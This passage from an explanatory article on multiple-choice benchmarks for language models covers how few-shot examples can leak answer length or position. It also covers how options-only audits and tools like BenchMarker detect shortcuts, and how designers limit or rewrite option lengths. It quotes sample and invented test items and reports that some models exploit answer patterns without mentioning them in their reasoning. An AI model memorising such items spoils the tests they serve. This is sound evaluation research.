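None of these examples is about ice, but a model that uses the length of their answers can choose B without any physics. For an item with a 13-word correct option, the evaluator would select examples with long answers, and the hint would again be right. An ordinary length cue, by contrast, misleads the model whenever the correct option is not the longest.

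The possible gain depends on how many options fit the length shown in the examples. Let *wᵢ* be the number of options of item *i* that are within the range, including the correct one. A model that uses the hint perfectly and otherwise guesses has a chance of 1/*wᵢ* of being right. Over *m* items, its average chance is

$$p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{w_i}$$

Suppose that in half of the items only the correct option fits the pattern, and that in the rest all four options fit. Then *p* = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing. If a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses the others, using the pattern to guess would raise its score from 70% to 85%. Real models would probably gain less, since they may not notice the pattern or follow it consistently.

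*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* gives an idea of how useful information about the correct option's length can be. The researchers tried to correct two models' preference for long options by sometimes replacing the final answer with the one favoured in the early layers. In one version, they told the program whether the correct option was shorter or longer than the distractors. The models themselves saw no examples and were not given this information.

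With this information, accuracy rose by 5 to 23 points when the correct option was short and by 0.6 to 2.5 points when it was long. On the bird questions without names, Qwen2.5-VL 7B rose from 26.6% to 48.4% with short correct options and from 93.4% to 95.0% with long ones. Without the information, a similar correction raised the first score to 45.5% but lowered the second to 24.7%. The method worked for both kinds of question only because it used information about the answer, so the researchers call the result an upper bound and not a usable correction.

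An evaluator can avoid this leak by matching on a length that can be measured without the answer key, such as the length of the question or the average length of its options. For the question about ice, these are six and seven words, and neither number indicates which option is correct.

### Why random selection does not remove a cue in the pool

Random selection cannot leak the length of an individual test item's answer, because it doesn't depend on the test item. But if correct options tend to be long throughout the pool, they will tend to be long in randomly chosen examples too.

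Suppose the longest option is correct in a share *q* of the pool, and the pool is large. The probability that it is correct in at least three of five random examples is

$$P = \sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,q^i(1-q)^{5-i}$$

With four options per question and no length cue, *q* would be about 25%. The table compares this with the 42% rate in the biology test WMDP-Bio and also gives the corresponding figures for 16 examples.

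| Longest option correct in the pool | At least three of five examples | All five examples | At least eight of 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 42% | 35% | 1.3% | 34% |

With five examples, the pattern appears in about 35% of prompts instead of 10%. Using 16 examples makes it much less likely to appear by chance, but only slightly less likely when the pool has the cue.

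If the evaluator draws new examples for each item, about 35% of the prompts will show the pattern. Drawing one set for the whole test instead creates a 35% chance that every prompt shows it, so two evaluators who follow the same procedure could get different scores for this reason alone.

A long correct option in three of five examples is a much weaker pattern than the one in Schoch and Ji's main experiment, where every example fitted. Their random examples came from datasets with little length cue, since the average lengths of the two classes differed by less than four words. Their finding that random examples counteract a length bias therefore may not hold for a pool like WMDP-Bio's.

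A length cue in the example pool raises the score only if the test items share it, which is likely when the same people wrote both. If the designers removed the cue from the test items but not from the examples, a model that follows it will choose long distractors and score too low.

Matching on the correct option's length can also make the pool's length cue more visible to the model. When an example's correct option is unusually long, it is more likely than average to be the longest of the options. So when the test item has a long correct option, the evaluator will tend to select examples that both show how long the answer should be and suggest choosing the longest option.

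## When matched examples raise a score, is the gain real, inflated or confounded?

When matched examples raise a score, there are four common explanations for the gain, and several can apply at once.

**The task or format became clearer.** The model may have already known the answers but failed to write them in a form the evaluator could score. This seems to explain more than half of the gain that Molfese and colleagues measured with a pattern search. Random examples from the same test show the format just as well as matched ones.

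**The examples supplied knowledge.** A solved question about why a tiled floor feels colder than a carpet nearly gives the answer to the one about the metal spoon. The question about sweating helps less, but it could still make the model more likely to use what it has learned about heat transfer.

**The examples revealed an answer pattern.** The correct options in the examples may share a letter or a typical length. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) also lists particular words and writing style among the features that models pick up from examples. A single example may be enough. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), models saw one solved example before judging whether one sentence follows from another, and most did best when that example's answer was "entailment" (it follows).

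**The prompt length changed.** Longer examples make the prompt longer, which can raise or lower the score regardless of what the examples are about. Length can also affect whether the model follows the required answer format. Dwivedi and Soni blame the growing prompt for Llama 3.3 70B's failures to do so.

Whether a gain is inflation depends on what the score is supposed to show:

| Source of the gain | Claim: the model knows the subject | Claim: the model can answer such questions after seeing similar solved ones |
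|---|---|---|
| Clearer format | Not inflation, because the earlier score was too low | Not inflation |
| Knowledge in the examples | Inflation | Not inflation, unless an example gives away the answer itself |
| Answer pattern | Inflation | Inflation |

The table omits longer prompts because length alone supplies neither knowledge nor answers. But prompt length is a confound for a different claim, that matching raised the score.

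### Should every model get the same prompt?

Researchers also disagree about whether to tune the prompt, including its examples, to each model. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, argue for tuning. A company that builds a product will adapt the prompt to whichever model it buys, so it needs to know which combination of model and prompt works best. A test with one prompt for all models measures only how well each model performs with that prompt.

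Researchers tuned prompts for five leading models from 2024 and compared the models' rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. On MMLU, tau was 0.40 after they tuned the instructions and 0.80 after they tuned the instructions and examples together. With five models and no ties, this means three pairs of models changed order in the first case and one pair in the second. On OpenBookQA, the values were −0.11 and 0.40.

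This is weak evidence that tuning reveals a better ranking. The models were already very good at OpenBookQA, so small differences could reorder them. Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the tuning to see how much its results vary, and on MMLU the method found no new combination of instructions and examples for one of the five models.

A larger experiment suggests that tuned examples add little once a model reasons before answering. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Average accuracy was 61.4% with a plain prompt and no examples, 66.2% when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 66.3% with both that request and up to three examples chosen by a program.

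They report that giving each model its best prompt changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt, but trailed it by 78.4% to 80.6% when each had its best prompt. Each of these scores has a margin of error of about three points, and picking the best of five prompts by their test scores favours lucky results. Claude also led, by 79.7% to 76.2%, when both models got the same request for step-by-step reasoning, so the reversal did not depend on choosing a separate prompt for each model.

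Tuning can also lower a score. Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.5% on MMLU-Pro with step-by-step reasoning alone, but 56.5% when the program chose both instructions and examples. The program had only 35 questions to draw examples from and another 35 for comparing prompts. A score of 70% on 35 questions has a standard error of almost eight points, so a prompt can easily score highest by luck. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) also found that prompt rankings are unstable on small sets of questions.

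The argument for identical prompts is that they stop developers from choosing the prompt that most favors their own model. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested the effect of such choices with six embedding models and about 40 wordings of the instruction per task. The fifth-place model rose to third when it got its best wording and the others kept the default. Any of the six could come first when it got its best wording and the others got their worst. A developer can gain this kind of advantage unintentionally by reporting the prompt that worked best during development.

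But giving every model the same examples can still favour one model over another. Li, Wu and colleagues found that sets of examples that raised one model's score tended to lower another's. This matters most when models have similar scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by only about 14% of the gap between the best and worst of 15 models, but some models moved by up to seven places because scores in the middle of the ranking were close together.

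Identical prompts are therefore better for supporting claims about models' knowledge, provided the evaluator averages scores over several sets of examples. Tuned prompts suit a company choosing a model for a product, if it puts the same effort into tuning prompts for every model and never uses the test items for tuning.

### How far can an answer pattern carry a score?

Nowak and colleagues built NonsenseQA, a test made of random words, which shows how high a pattern alone can raise a score. Each of its 1,000 questions is five to 20 words long and has four options of one to six words each. The researchers tested 13 models of up to about 30 billion parameters, using five examples from a separate pool of 100 questions.

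The correct option was moved to the same position in the examples and in the test item. In one run, five examples with the answer A came before a test item whose answer was also A. A model that copied the letter from the examples would score 100%. If the correct option had been moved only in the test items, copying would have scored no better than guessing on average.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent for eight of the models. The last column gives results with the remedy Nowak and colleagues propose.

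| Model | Lettered options, letter as answer | Dashes, full text as answer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | 95.2 | 49.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 89.1 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.1 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 72.8 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.4 | 26.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 40.3 | 30.4 |

Nowak and colleagues also report medians above 95% for some models, and they find that models differ in how they use the pattern. The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b refers openly to the examples' answers. Qwen3 8B's reasoning does not mention them, but the model still averages 66.7%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Gemma 3 27B benefits from the pattern in only some runs.

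One check on the result is unclear because the paper's text and its detailed results disagree. According to the text, all models score about 25% when the correct options stay in their original random positions, which form no pattern. The table of detailed results shows 34% to 99% in the column for the original order. The averages in that table fit four runs per model instead of the expected five, so the column probably contains one of the runs with moved answers.

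The effect on NonsenseQA is something like an upper limit, because a model can use only the pattern to answer a meaningless question. The same manipulation had a smaller effect for most models on CommonsenseQA, where the questions make sense. All 13 models scored higher with the correct options in matching positions than in the original order, by a median of 2.5 points. However, Nemotron 3 Nano rose from 63.9% to 88.9%, and gpt-oss-20b from 74.3% to 84.4%. Such gains are inflation under either claim about the model.

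### Identical labels and full-text answers

The remedy replaces each option's letter with a dash and requires the model to finish by repeating its chosen option word for word. A program then extracts this answer, compares its embedding with those of the options, and counts the most similar option as the model's choice. In a trial with one model, this took about 3% more computing time.

On NonsenseQA, the remedy lowered the 13 models' average score from 66.8% to 34.7%. Most of the drop comes from the full-text answers, which brought six models close to chance even when the options kept their letters. With dashes alone, Qwen3 14B and gpt-oss-20b still scored high.

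The remedy does not completely remove the pattern. Nowak and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that most of the models that had scored 95% fall back to roughly 25%, but in their results the two models with averages above 95% fell only to 54% and 49%. A model can still learn that the first listed option is always correct, whatever its label, and the researchers acknowledge that their method does not correct for position.

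The table shows how the remedy affected the variance in a model's accuracy when the correct option moves from one position to another on ordinary benchmarks. Each value is the geometric mean, over the 13 models, of the variance with the remedy divided by the variance without it. A value below 1 means that the remedy made scores more stable.

| Benchmark | Variance ratio |
|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.11 |
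| INCLUDE (exam questions in four European languages) | 0.23 |
| ARC | 0.33 |
| GPQA | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.99 |

On GPQA, the researchers moved the correct option only in the test items, not in the examples. The variance still fell by half, so the remedy also helps when nobody has deliberately added a pattern. The reductions were larger on the first three benchmarks partly because the remedy removed a pattern the researchers had added.

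On MMLU-Pro, the remedy hardly changed the variance on average, with a mean ratio of 0.99. That average depends on one model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 whose variance fell by 96%. Without it, the mean ratio would be about 1.29, which is an increase in variance. For gpt-oss-20b, the variance almost quadrupled.

The pattern in the examples also did not help most models on MMLU-Pro. With lettered options, 12 of the 13 models scored higher in the original order than their average with the correct options in matching positions, though for one the difference was negligible. Phi-4 had one of the largest gaps, scoring 58.5% in the original order and about 41.7% on average in matching positions. With the remedy, the gap was nearly as large, at 52.8% and 38.3%. Nowak and colleagues attribute this to the models' reliance on position, which the remedy leaves in place. That reliance explains why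 the variance stayed high, but not why the matching examples did so little to offset it.

The remedy has little effect on accuracy. In the original order, the average of the 13 models rose from 73.5% to 74.0% on CommonsenseQA and fell from 55.4% to 52.9% on MMLU-Pro. But the remedy does not protect against a length cue, because the model still sees all the options in full and can pick the longest.

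### How a length cue shows up in the results

An evaluator can often recognise a length cue by scoring the items whose longest option is correct separately from the rest.

Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the items in a four-option test and guesses the rest. It scores 50% + 0.5 × 25% = 62.5%. The longest option is correct in 42% of the items, as in the biology test WMDP-Bio. The evaluator then adds matched examples, and the model learns from them to guess the longest option whenever it doesn't know the answer.

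Every guess now succeeds in the 42% of items where the longest option is correct, so accuracy on them rises to 100%. Every guess fails in the other 58%, so accuracy there drops to 50%, the share that the model can answer without guessing. Accuracy on the whole test is 0.42 × 100% + 0.58 × 50% = 71%.

The score has risen by 8.5 points although the model knows no more than before. If the examples had improved its understanding instead, both groups should have risen. The evaluator can estimate what the score would be without the cue by changing the weights of the groups. Let *L* be the accuracy where the longest option is correct, *N* the accuracy elsewhere and *c* the chance of a correct random guess:

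$$\text{corrected score} = c\,L + (1-c)\,N$$

This is the score on a test where choosing the longest option works only as well as random guessing. The table shows the formula's results for the example, in per cent.

| What the examples changed | Longest option correct | Other items | Whole test | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| The model guesses the longest option | 100 | 50 | 71 | 62.5 |
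| The model understands more | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Some of both | 86 | 60 | 70.9 | 66.5 |

In the last row, about four of the 8.4 points remain after the correction. The formula assumes that the model knows the answers equally often in both groups. If questions with a long correct option are easier or harder than the rest, the correction will be somewhat off.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) applies the same logic to image classifiers that may rely on an object's surface texture. It scores images in which texture and object agree separately from those in which they conflict, and counts how often a classifier chooses the class that the texture suggests. The counterpart in a multiple-choice test is how often the model picks the longest option when that option is wrong. In the example, this rate would rise from 12.5% to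 50% in the second group.

Weak cues are hard to detect in this way. In a test of 1,000 items, a model that followed the cue in every guess would get about 72 fewer answers right in the second group. If it followed the cue in only a tenth of its guesses, it would get about seven fewer right, which could easily be chance.

The comparison also misses the leak that occurs when the evaluator chooses examples whose correct options match the test item's correct option in length. Length then points to the right answer whether that answer is long or short, so scores rise in both groups, just as they would if the model understood more. To detect this leak, the evaluator can rerun the test with examples whose correct options match one of the item's distractors in length. A model that uses the length hint will choose that distractor more often, and its score will fall.

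### An experiment that separates the explanations

A crossed experiment separates the effects of type and length by testing each item with four kinds of prompt. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Length not matched | Length matched |
|---|---|---|
| **Type not matched** | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| **Type matched** | 65.0% | 66.0% |

A comparison of the first cell with the last would show a gain of four points and no way to divide it. With all four cells, the evaluator can measure the effect of type matching twice, once without length matching and once with it, and take the average. Writing *p* for accuracy, with 0 for no matching, *T* for type and *L* for length:

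$$\text{effect of type} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_T - p_0) + (p_{TL} - p_L)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(3.0 + 3.5) = 3.25 \text{ points}$$

The same calculation gives 0.75 points for length matching. The two rules could also strengthen or weaken each other. Here, length matching adds 0.5 points without type matching and 1.0 points with it, an interaction of 0.5 points.

The evaluator should match on the length of the question, which reveals nothing about the answer, and use the same number of examples in every cell. Using one fixed set of examples introduces an error that adding more test items does not remove. Drawing the examples separately for each item avoids this error.

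Crossing the two rules is difficult when question type and length are correlated. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of models' internal states, compared mathematics problems with short factual questions. The mathematics problems were so much longer that strict matching by length left only 20 usable examples. Broad length bands keep more of the pool but match less closely. If the pool contains no short mathematics problems, the experiment cannot separate the effects of length and type for that subject.

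Length matching gives long test items longer prompts than random selection would, so a gain could come from prompt length rather than the match. Using fewer examples for those items would equalize prompt length, but the number of examples would then be a confound. The experiment by Perez and colleagues had this problem, since its prompts with short examples also contained many more of them.

A scrambled prompt of the same length can show whether length matters. The evaluator shuffles the words of the examples, so that the prompt keeps its length and vocabulary but loses its content. The question about electricity could turn into this:

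```
Best which copper of electricity these rubber?
A. Conducts
B. Materials
C. Glass
D. Wood dry
Answer: B
```

One control shuffles the text of the examples but keeps the layout and the answer letter. If the shuffled examples raise the score as much as the intact ones do, the gain came from the format, the letter pattern or the length. Shuffling the letters and the word "Answer" too would remove the first two explanations and leave only the length.

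*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used such a control in a copying task. The model reads four unrelated words, then the first two again, and must produce the third. The researchers tested it with no examples, with two solved examples, and with the words of those examples in scrambled order. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent over six sets of words, from rare to common.

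| Model | No examples | Two examples | Scrambled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 15.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 |
| Pythia 160M | 51.3 | 70.7 | 54.3 |
| Pythia 410M | 74.8 | 92.2 | 49.2 |
| Pythia 1B | 83.1 | 89.0 | 44.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 79.2 | 97.3 | 58.7 |

The smallest model gained as much from scrambled text as from intact examples, so its gain didn't come from what the examples demonstrated. The three largest models scored much lower with scrambled text than with no examples, so a longer prompt alone can't explain why intact examples helped them.

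Pythia 410M scored 43 points higher with intact examples than with the scrambled ones used as a control, but only 17 points higher than with no examples, so most of the 43 points reflect the harm done by scrambling. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate this harm from the benefit of coherent examples.

Wrong answers in the examples can do similar damage. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), models counted objects in pictures. With 32 examples whose answers had been shuffled, the largest version of Qwen3-VL fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the smallest stayed at about 63.5%. The smallest model was the least affected in both studies, perhaps because it made little use of the examples even when they were intact.

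Adding neutral text is a gentler way to control for prompt length. *RoutePrism* (2026), which examines how the order of building up an AI agent's memory affects its answers, padded the compared prompts with neutral text until they were equally long. The order effect remained, and two other forms of padding gave similar results. In a further test, the researchers put text before and after the material so that the question also began at the same point in each prompt. An evaluator can pad few-shot prompts in the same way.

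Random text is another option, though researchers have used it mainly to study models' internal states. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, replaced the examples in a news classification task with random text of equal length. The random text produced between 11% and 79% of the internal change that the real examples did. Nine of the 12 models were below 40%, although the paper's summary gives the range as 40% to 79%.

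Ovcharov also blocked Llama 3.3 70B from using the examples when it chose its answer. The model's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, compared with 58.3% for a prompt without examples. Ovcharov concludes that the content of the examples did harm while the added length helped. But the test had 204 items, so the difference between 58.3% and 59.3% is two items, far too few to show that length helped.

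With these controls, each explanation of a gain makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Clearer format | Scrambled examples with an intact layout keep much of the gain, and fewer answers are unreadable |
| Knowledge in the examples | The gain disappears when the examples come from another subject |
| Answer pattern | The gain disappears when the evaluator varies the letters and relative lengths of the examples' correct options |
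| Longer prompt | Neutral padding of the same length produces a similar gain |

**Comparing the same items in pairs.** Every prompt should come with the same test items, so that the evaluator can count the items whose result changes. Let *b* be the number that the model answers correctly only with matched examples and *c* the number it answers correctly only with random ones. If matching makes no difference, *b* and *c* should be about equal. McNemar's test, which both Aali and colleagues and Bayat Makou and colleagues used, checks this. For large numbers, it is approximately

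$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Suppose that type matching raises the score on 1,000 items from 62% to 65% by changing 60 answers from wrong to right (*b*) and 30 from right to wrong (*c*). Then *z* is about 3.2, and chance alone would produce a difference this large in about two of 1,000 experiments. If the evaluator treated the two scores as coming from different sets of items, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, and chance alone would produce one this large in about one experiment in six.

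Pairing helps less when the examples change many answers in both directions. With *b* = 120 and *c* = 90, the gain is still three points, but *z* falls to 2.1. An interaction between type and length is even harder to detect. Its standard error is about twice that of the effect of type or length alone, so detecting one of the same size takes about four times as many items.

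## How do benchmark designers find and remove length cues?

An evaluator can balance the lengths of the options in the examples, but a length cue in the test items stays until the designers change or remove those items. Designers can find a cue by scoring the strategy of always choosing the longest option, or by hiding the question and checking how often a model still answers correctly. They can weaken the cue by limiting how much option lengths differ, rewriting distractors, or dropping items, though methods that change the test more can also do more damage to it.

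### The longest-option score

The simplest audit needs no language model. A program picks the longest option of every item and counts how often it is correct. If several options tie for longest, the program should give partial credit:

$$\text{longest-option score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{h_i}{t_i}$$

Here *m* is the number of items, and *tᵢ* is the number of options that tie for longest in item *i*. The value *hᵢ* is 1 if the correct option is among them and 0 otherwise. A score well above random guessing means the test has a length cue.

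Ties for the longest option can change whether a benchmark appears to have a length cue. Wang and colleagues counted how often the correct option was the longest in six sets of medical questions with images. In the table, the fourth column apparently includes ties and the last column excludes them, so the score from always choosing the longest option lies between the two. All figures except the number of questions are percentages.

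| Benchmark | Questions | Random guessing | Correct option longest or tied | Correct option the only longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBOSS | 649 | 17.2 | 27.9 | 13.3 |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 1,621 | 25.0 | 34.1 | 32.1 |
| MMMU-HM | 1,718 | 26.0 | 48.9 | 15.1 |
| MedThinkVQA | 720 | 20.0 | 41.7 | 38.5 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 14.8 |
| NEJM Image Challenge | 1,007 | 20.0 | 24.9 | 22.3 |

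MedThinkVQA has a strong length cue, since choosing the longest option would score about twice as much as guessing. MMMU-HM may have no length cue, although it looks even worse in the fourth column. Its correct option is the single longest in only 15% of questions, and if the ties for longest involve two to four options each, choosing the longest option would score between 24% and 32%.

Researchers can get different scores for the same test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports 46% for WMDP-Bio, while Farrell and colleagues found 42%. The difference may come from how each group handled ties, or from one group counting characters and the other counting words or tokens.

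A strategy of always picking the longest option can score near chance even when a benchmark contains length cues. If the correct option is often the longest in biology questions and the shortest in mathematics questions, the two cues can cancel out in the overall score. Designers can find both by scoring each subject separately and by also testing a strategy of always picking the shortest option.

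### Options-only accuracy

Hiding the question tests for all the cues in the options at once. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models this way on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of 12 combinations, the model significantly beat the majority baseline, which is the score for always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 70B scored 58.5%, about 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a model wrote the distractors, so a difference in style may have revealed the answers.

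The prompts in this experiment contained 5 to 25 solved examples, which also left out the question. The models could therefore have learned a cue such as length from the examples. A test without examples would have shown how much the examples contributed, but the researchers left that to later work.

Memorised answers were probably not the main cause. The researchers also ran prompts that kept the question but left the options blank, or replaced all four with the correct one. Only a model that remembered the answer letter could do well on these prompts, and the models barely beat the baseline in a single case.

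In another test, the models judged each option alone as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, they scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, even after the researchers converted the judgements to a comparable scale. The models therefore seem to gain from comparing options, which they would have to do to use relative length. They could also be comparing the content, for example by looking for the odd one out.

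A model trained to guess can find cues that other models miss. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on answer options and features such as each option's rank by length. It scored 38.1% on 3,743 unseen questions, compared with 22.1% for random guessing. Thirteen set-ups of ordinary open models, given the options alone, averaged 29.7% on the full collection of 7,706 questions. A low options-only score from an ordinary model is therefore weak evidence that a test has no cues.

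### Does options-only success mean that a test is flawed?

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues suggest that a model with high options-only accuracy may work out the missing question and then answer it, although many researchers treat such accuracy as proof of a flaw. Balepur's team had Llama 2 guess the question for ARC items. In 43 cases, the model picked the correct option and invented a question that one of the options answered. The invented question meant the same as the original in 42% of these cases.

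Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, extend the argument to 12 newer models, with no examples in the prompt. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC without seeing the questions. The researchers classified the strategies in 180 chains of reasoning from three of the models. The models sometimes relied on superficial cues, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, eliminated false statements, looked for what the options had in common or guessed the question.

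On ARC, the guessed questions matched the originals in 83% of cases where the model answered correctly and 9% where it answered incorrectly. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Superficial cues were also less common in the reasoning behind correct answers than incorrect ones. Balepur and colleagues conclude that options-only success can come from the skills a test should measure, so it doesn't by itself show that the test is faulty.

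Two benchmarks with the same options-only accuracy could have very different amounts of inflation. A model can still use a length cue in the ordinary test, but it gains nothing from inferring the question when the question is in the prompt.

But a guessed question that matches the original doesn't show how the model chose its answer. Suppose a model sees only the four options of the spoon question and picks "Metal draws heat from the hand faster" because it is the longest. If it is then asked to guess the question, it will probably suggest something close to the original, like "Why does metal feel cold?" If it had picked "Metal reflects light", its guess would have been wrong too. Matches would then be common when the model answers correctly and rare when it doesn't, even though it chose every answer by length.

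A model's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked for this by planting cues such as duplicate options, and the written reasoning did include them. But a small difference in length is less obvious. In the experiment with random words, Qwen3 8B benefited from a pattern that was never mentioned in its reasoning.

### How BenchMarker separates shortcuts from inferred questions

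*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to check questions automatically. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are each given only the options, and each chooses an answer and then guesses the question. Another model judges whether the guess has the same meaning as the original. BenchMarker reports a shortcut if the three models, by majority vote, find the correct option but not the question.

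On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, this rule reduces the estimated share of items with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The models solved 83% of the items without seeing the question, but they had usually guessed the question correctly. BenchMarker still found shortcuts in 31% of HellaSwag items and 12% of MMLU items.

The 6% may be too low, because the models choose an answer before they guess the question. If a model chooses the answer by length and then guesses a question that matches the original, the item will pass the audit. In the human check, annotators labelled 271 items by comparing the guessed question with the original, and GPT-5 agreed with them 82% of the time. This supports the automatic comparison of questions, but not the assumption that a match means the model used no shortcut.

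Removing the items with detected shortcuts did not change the ranking of ten models. When Balepur and colleagues pooled all 12 benchmarks, average accuracy was about 77% both on those items and on the rest. If shortcuts had inflated the scores, accuracy on the affected items should have been higher, unless those items were harder in other ways. Removing the items with at least two writing errors did change the ranking, moving some models by two places.

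BenchMarker's shortcut test does not separate length from other shortcuts, so designers who want to know how much length contributes can change the lengths of the options and rerun the options-only test, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Limits on option length

A limit on length can keep a cue out of new items. *TRIP-Evaluate*, a test of 837 four-option questions about transport, uses the ratio of the longest option to the shortest. Gong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIP-Evaluate*, define it as

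$$r = \frac{\ell_{\text{longest}}}{\ell_{\text{shortest}}}$$

with both lengths apparently counted in characters without spaces. An item passes if *r* is at most 1.25. It can also pass with a ratio of up to 1.35, but only if the correct option is not the longest and the shortest option is not obviously perfunctory.

The question about heated gas from earlier fails this test badly. Its correct option, "It expands, provided that the pressure stays the same", has 45 characters without spaces, and "It loses energy" has 13, so *r* is about 3.5. To pass, every distractor would need at least 36 characters:

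```
What happens to a fixed amount of gas as its temperature rises?
A. It becomes heavier, even though none is added
B. It turns into a liquid and fills its container
C. It expands, provided that the pressure stays the same
D. It loses energy because its particles slow down
```

The ratio is now 1.18, but the correct option is still the longest. A test made up of such items would comply with the rule, yet a model could score 100% by always choosing the longest option. The smaller difference in length should be harder for a model to notice, but designers still have to check how well that strategy scores.

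*EgoTools*, a set of videos filmed from the viewpoint of people using tools, comes with 1,000 questions that each have eight options. Tian, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EgoTools*, compare the correct option with the spread of the distractors:

$$z = \frac{L_{\text{ans}} - \mu_{\text{dist}}}{\sigma_{\text{dist}}}$$

*L*ₐₙₛ is the length of the correct option in characters, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the seven distractor lengths. An item needs repair if *z* is above 1.5 or below −1.5. In an early version of the test, the average *z* was about +2.21, so correct options were typically far longer than the distractors. After the repairs, the average was −0.15, and every item was within the limits.

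The two rules can disagree, as these invented eight-option items show:

| Lengths of the distractors | Correct option | Ratio *r* | *z* | TRIP-Evaluate rule | EgoTools rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 41, 42, 43, 44, 44 | 45 | 1.13 | 1.9 | Pass | Fail |
| 22, 26, 34, 42, 50, 58, 62 | 63 | 2.86 | 1.5 (just under the limit) | Fail | Pass |

In the first item, the distractors are so similar in length that one extra character makes the correct option fail the EgoTools rule. In the second, the distractors vary so much that a correct option 50% longer than their average passes. If all the distractors had the same length, *σ* would be zero and *z* undefined. The correct option is the longest in both items, so designers who use either rule still need to check how often that happens across the test.

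A length limit also leaves other cues in place. Without the video, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 42.7% on EgoTools, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Tian and colleagues attribute this to common sense and remaining cues in the options. The model could also read the question, so the score doesn't measure how much of the length cue remains.

Strict length limits can make the wording unnatural. A short answer may need padding to match a long one, and numbers can be impossible to match. Not counting the space, "9 m" and "12 m" have two and three characters, a ratio of 1.5. Writing "9.0 m" and "12.0 m" would lower the ratio to 1.25, which just passes, but would suggest a precision that the question may not support. Shortening the correct option instead can remove a condition that makes it true, as it would for the gas.

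### Rewriting the distractors

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when designers repair existing items. They started from questions whose correct option was longer than all the others and had GPT-5.4 rewrite distractors under these rules:

- Change one or two distractors, and leave the question, the correct option and the order of the options alone.
- Make at least one distractor five or more characters longer than the correct option.
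- Keep each distractor wrong, without adding a new diagnosis, body part, number or cause.
- Do not add filler such as "in this patient".
- Leave the item unchanged if no safe edit is possible.

Writing out an abbreviation is often enough to remove a length cue. For example, expanding "COPD" to "Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" makes it longer than "Acute pulmonary embolism" without changing its meaning. The researchers repaired 306 of 375 candidate items from JAMA Clinical Challenge, MedThinkVQA and the NEJM Image Challenge.

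They then ran 17 model set-ups 20 times on the original and repaired versions. Average accuracy fell by 6.58 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.59 to 7.60. The table shows the changes in percentage points for some of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Choice of a rewritten distractor | Choice of an unchanged distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.8 | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −6.3 | +8.6 | −2.3 |
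| MedGemma 27B | −9.3 | +13.6 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −6.5 | +8.6 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | −10.7 | +14.1 | −3.5 |
| Average of all 17 | −6.58 | +9.47 | −2.87 |

The models chose the longer distractors more often and the unchanged ones less often. If the repairs had only made the questions harder, the extra errors should have spread over all the distractors. GPT-5.4's changes were small enough to be due to chance, which fits the other evidence that capable models depend less on length.

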